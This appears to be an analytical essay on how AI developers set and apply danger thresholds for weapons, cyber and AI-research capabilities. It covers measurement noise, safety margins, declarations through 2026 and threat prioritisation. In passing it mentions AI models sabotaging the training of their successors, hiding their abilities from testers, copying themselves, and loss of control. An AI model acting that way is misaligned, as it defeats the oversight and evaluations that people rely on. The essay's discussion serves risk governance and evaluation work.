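| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | No formal level | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress |
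| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets experts develop highly dangerous new ones | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened critical systems without human help | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated self-improvement, or progress at five times the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Lower: substantially speeds up AI progress. Higher: fully automates a research team's work |

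Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws the most detailed line between known and new weapons. A model reaches the lower level, for known weapons, if it significantly helps someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It reaches the higher level if it lets a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs develop and use a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) still listed this July version as current on 2 December.

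Separate thresholds for each danger have two advantages over a single general threshold. They can distinguish between models with similar general capability. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, for example, had almost the same general scores, but Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest models at exploiting software flaws. Separate thresholds also let a developer match the safeguard to the danger, since a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology does not stop a model from sabotaging the training of its successor.

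But separate thresholds cover only the dangers a policy lists. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cyber risk was a main reason for the restrictions on its strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) it named cybersecurity as an area where misuse could do serious damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to count as a core threat, but finds it odd to leave them out and thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

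Developers also set their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed saw conflicts of interest as a problem and generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify. Competition also weakens thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt by itself from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to every measure it thinks the danger calls for.

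### Limits on the risk itself

A regulator could set a limit on risk instead of on computing power or capability. Other industries do this. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

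In principle, a limit on risk would determine where to put a capability line. Suppose criminals attempt some attack ten times a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and society will accept at most $100 million a year in added expected damage. AI may then raise the success rate by at most one percentage point, because 10 × 0.01 × $1 billion is $100 million. Testers could look for the level of AI capability that produces this rise and draw the line there. But if criminals actually make 100 attempts a year, the limit falls to a tenth of a percentage point, and the line is too high.

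Estimates of catastrophic risks can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, with highly capable AI, spans a factor of nearly 90, so a model could plausibly meet or break any limit within that range. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that someone must decide how to weigh harms against benefits. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability lines, then relying mainly on those lines. That seems the best use of such uncertain numbers, because developers have to explain why a line is where it is, but a release doesn't hinge on a fragile calculation.

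### What developers have declared

Developers have rarely declared that a model has definitely crossed a threshold. More often, they have added safeguards because they could not rule out that it had. The table lists the main declarations and precautions up to December 2026.

| Date | Developer and model | Danger | Declaration or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | Could not rule out the lower level, so added safeguards |
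| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Reached an early-warning level below the formal one |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | Reached an early-warning level |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Judged below the line, but published a report on sabotage risk |
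| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | No formal level, but limited access to selected partners |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | New weapons | Judged below the higher level, but added safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Rated Critical |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | New weapons | Judged below the higher level, but kept the added safeguards |
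| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | New weapons | Judged below the higher level |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, the company's research as a whole | AI research | Declared the line met, on expected progress |

The dates are a poor guide to when each danger became serious, because companies define their levels differently and adopted them at different times. They do show that biology safeguards came early, before any published laboratory trial had found that AI clearly helped novices. Developers were acting on written tests, expert opinion, and the possibility that they had missed something.

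Anthropic has used safeguards against new weapons even when it judged a model to be below the higher level. In June it put Mythos 5 below that level, but called the conclusion "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore released the public version, Fable 5, with filters that restrict advanced biological research. In September it also put Mythos 5.1 below the higher level, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch, but it kept the filters.

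In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's November judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher level either. In the exercise behind that judgement, graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have counted as crossing the level. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is close to it or far below it.

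Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met in November, one day after publishing its assessment that Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, because the assessment covers only Mythos 5.2, while the declaration rests on the progress Anthropic expects. Mowshowitz disputes the assessment, given METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work.

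### Sharp lines on gradual measures

If a danger grows smoothly, a model just below a threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it. Testers also can't measure ability precisely enough to tell the two apart. For example, when experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped with chemical weapons planning, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

When measurements are this noisy, the burden of proof can matter more than where the threshold is set. Suppose a danger becomes unacceptable at a true ability of 50 points and the tests have a standard error of 5 points. A cautious company adds safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, so it adds them for any measured score above 41.8. A permissive company adds them only when it is 95% sure that the model is above the threshold, which requires a score of at least 58.2.

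| True ability | Chance that the permissive company adds safeguards | Chance that the cautious company adds them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Under 0.1% | 36% |
| 45 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 55 | 26% | 99.6% |
| 60 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

The permissive company misses a model 5 points over the line about three times in four. The cautious company catches nearly every one of these, but also restricts about three-quarters of models 5 points under the line. In biology, those false alarms keep legitimate researchers from getting answers. They are still probably the less harmful mistake when the alternative is an epidemic, and a company can reduce the harm by giving vetted researchers access, as Anthropic does.

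The website gentic.news argues that uncertain measurement biases companies towards concluding that a threshold hasn't been crossed, and proposes intermediate warning levels. The permissive column shows how such a bias could arise. Companies have partly corrected for it by acting when they can't rule a danger out. Intermediate levels would help because companies could tighten safeguards step by step as the risk gradually rises, and Anthropic's biology filters already work much like one of these levels. Anthropic had concluded by March 2025 that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete groups.

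Defining a threshold can be as hard as measuring a model against it. Anthropic replaced its AI-research threshold in February 2026 and revised the new one in April and July. The current version requires "double the rate of progress", meaning two years of progress in one. If a company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet the threshold by itself.

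The July revision settled a case that earlier versions had left open. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5 because the easy ideas had run out, but AI adds 5, keeping progress at 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but under the July version the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the steady trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

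This distinction is sensible, but a company invites suspicion when it revises a threshold as its models approach it. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's rules as "serious but not literal". Outsiders could check a revision more easily if the company also said whether its models cross the threshold as previously worded. Without that comparison, they can't tell from the revised threshold whether the danger has grown.

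### Safety margins, saturated tests and sudden change

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer should start on them before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a dangerous skill rises by 14 points a year, the developer tests every six months, and safeguards take another six months to build. A model just under the threshold for starting that work at one test could be 7 points over it at the next, and 14 points over by the time the safeguards are ready. The threshold therefore has to be set with a margin of 14 points below the dangerous level. A surprise as large as Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cyber would add about 8 points to that margin, and if progress were twice as fast, the original 14 points would have to be 28.

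Anthropic's first policy included such a margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from danger, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It considered this shortcoming a minimal risk while capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale", but thought precise predictions might become necessary later. The new policy dropped the fixed figure. Google DeepMind instead sets early-warning levels below its formal ones, which gives a margin without a precise forecast, provided the next rise in capability is not too steep.

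Margins become harder to judge once tests saturate, because evaluators no longer have failed tests as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research. Anthropic then has to rely more on its staff's opinions, and in February it had already called its assessments in this area more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

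An early-warning level is also useless if people notice too late that a model has crossed it. In July, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 5 had not crossed the AI-research line. In November, METR concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning level. By then, Anthropic was days from declaring the full threshold met.

A sudden change would be harder still to catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In biology, the exercises have found modest gains with each model, but Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point, when someone overcomes the models' usual failures, and doubts that the current method would catch it in advance. The worry is reasonable, because poor judgement and the other failures keep the models below the higher level, and a developer could fix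 them abruptly.

Testers can get some warning by helping a model with its weakest step. If an expert supplies the judgement and the model does everything else well, its judgement is the only remaining obstacle. The test can show how much depends on that obstacle, but not when a developer will remove it.

Some people would base thresholds on events rather than scores. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a bird flu alert in 2023, when officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger action. Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each paired in advance with a response. For example, proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biology would lead to wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a threshold in biology in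 2026, but says no response followed because nobody had decided on one beforehand.

Agreeing on the response beforehand removes one source of delay and would improve any kind of threshold. But evidence of real use comes only after the use has happened, so where one success would be a catastrophe, event triggers can supplement tests but can't replace them.

A developer can also gain a safety margin by slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause helps with any danger that depends on public access, including dangers that no test covers. It does less to reduce the danger from models the company already uses internally.

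### Four ways to order threats

Governments and developers cannot prepare for every danger at once, so they need to prioritize. They can rank dangers by when they are likely to arrive, how much harm they could do, how long defences take to build, or whom AI enables first, but these criteria often produce different rankings.

Suppose one team has to build defences against two dangers and can work on only one at a time.

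| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrival | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time needed to build defences | 3 months | 24 months |
| Latest safe start | Month 9 | Now |
| Harm per year without defences | 10 units | 100 units |

If the team ranks the threats by arrival date, A comes first. The team finishes A's defences in month 3 and B's in month 27, three months after B arrives, and B does 25 units of harm in that time. If the team ranks them by latest safe start, B comes first. The team then finishes B's defences in month 24, just in time, and A's in month 27. By then A has done harm for 15 months at 10 units a year, a total of 12.5 units, so starting with the more distant threat halves the harm.

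The best order depends on severity as well as timing. If A did more than 20 units of harm a year, the team should start with A instead. Faster progress brings the dangers closer without speeding up the defences. If both dangers arrived in half the time, starting with B would still be slightly better, but the total harm would be 117.5 units. Hiring a second team would then prevent far more harm than choosing the right order.

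Ranking threats by whom AI enables first is useful because it shows whom to watch. Anthropic and OpenAI both place helping novices with known weapons at the lower level and helping experts with new ones at the higher level. This order assumes that models will master known methods before they can contribute to new ones, which is plausible for written advice. But novices also have to do the physical work, and no published trial has shown that models let them complete it. Meanwhile, Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

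Experts may therefore gain real help before most novices do, even though the higher level is the one that concerns experts. That order would give defenders some warning, because relatively few people have the training and many of them work in institutions that can monitor them. Once novices can succeed, there will be many more possible attackers, and monitoring them individually will be impractical. Evidence that AI helps experts would be a reason to start on defences that work against anyone, such as screening DNA orders.

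### Published rankings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by their source (misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole) and does not rank them. That is defensible for an international review, because the types of evidence differ so much. Researchers can count fraud victims, while the evidence on loss of control comes mostly from tests. But a government with a limited budget can't use such a list to decide which risks to address first.

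OpenAI's April 2025 framework sorts dangers into two tiers. Biology and chemistry, cyber and AI self-improvement have formal levels. Other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or hide their abilities from testers, get further research instead. To qualify for formal levels, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either sudden or irreversible. It must be measurable because nobody can enforce a threshold they can't test for. But this means a danger can be in the lower tier because tests for it are poor rather than because it is less serious.

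Anthropic's risk reports rate each threat in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it stayed within "low", and that it rated the risk from automated research "low" too. In June Anthropic had rated the risk from new weapons "low", while adding that it was higher than for any previous model. Because all four threats have the same label, readers can't tell from the labels which one most deserves more funding. Rough numerical ranges would be more useful, even if they were very wide.

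The known-weapons rating changed because Anthropic discovered that its biology filters had not been running on contractors' chats for 11 months, not because of a change in capability. The Next Web considers this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. A ranking of threats therefore has to cover both the models' capabilities and the state of their safeguards, which can fail suddenly.

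The published rankings differ most on cyber risk. OpenAI makes it one of three main categories and has rated it at the company's highest level, while Anthropic's policy gives it no formal level. The disagreement is partly about whether to rank threats by when they arrive or by their worst plausible outcome. Cyber comes first by arrival date, since criminals already use AI in real attacks and models can complete long simulated ones, but ordering threats by date can postpone defences that take years to build. Many people would rank an engineered epidemic or loss of control above cyber by worst plausible outcome, although a list limited to the worst catastrophes can leave out the danger that is already doing damage.

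### When a single ranking is enough

A single ranking of models by general capability is enough to choose which ones to inspect. Dangerous skills mostly rise with general capability over years, so the most capable new models are the right ones to test first. The ranking is also enough for setting safeguards that protect against many dangers at once. A stolen model could help with hacking, biology and fraud, so it is reasonable to tighten security around a model as its general capability grows.

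A danger needs to be tracked separately when a decision depends on it, because models of similar general capability can differ widely in a particular skill. Separate tracking is also needed for narrow biological tools, which a general ranking misses, and for dangers that need different defences. Loss of control needs its own measures of propensity and access, because neither can be reliably inferred from a capability score.

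Even a separate score for each danger isn't enough if it measures only the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The two would get the same score on any test of underlying ability, but a criminal could do much more with unrestricted access to Mythos than with Fable. A regulator therefore has to track who can use each version and which safeguards are running, and update that record whenever either changes, even if there is no new model.
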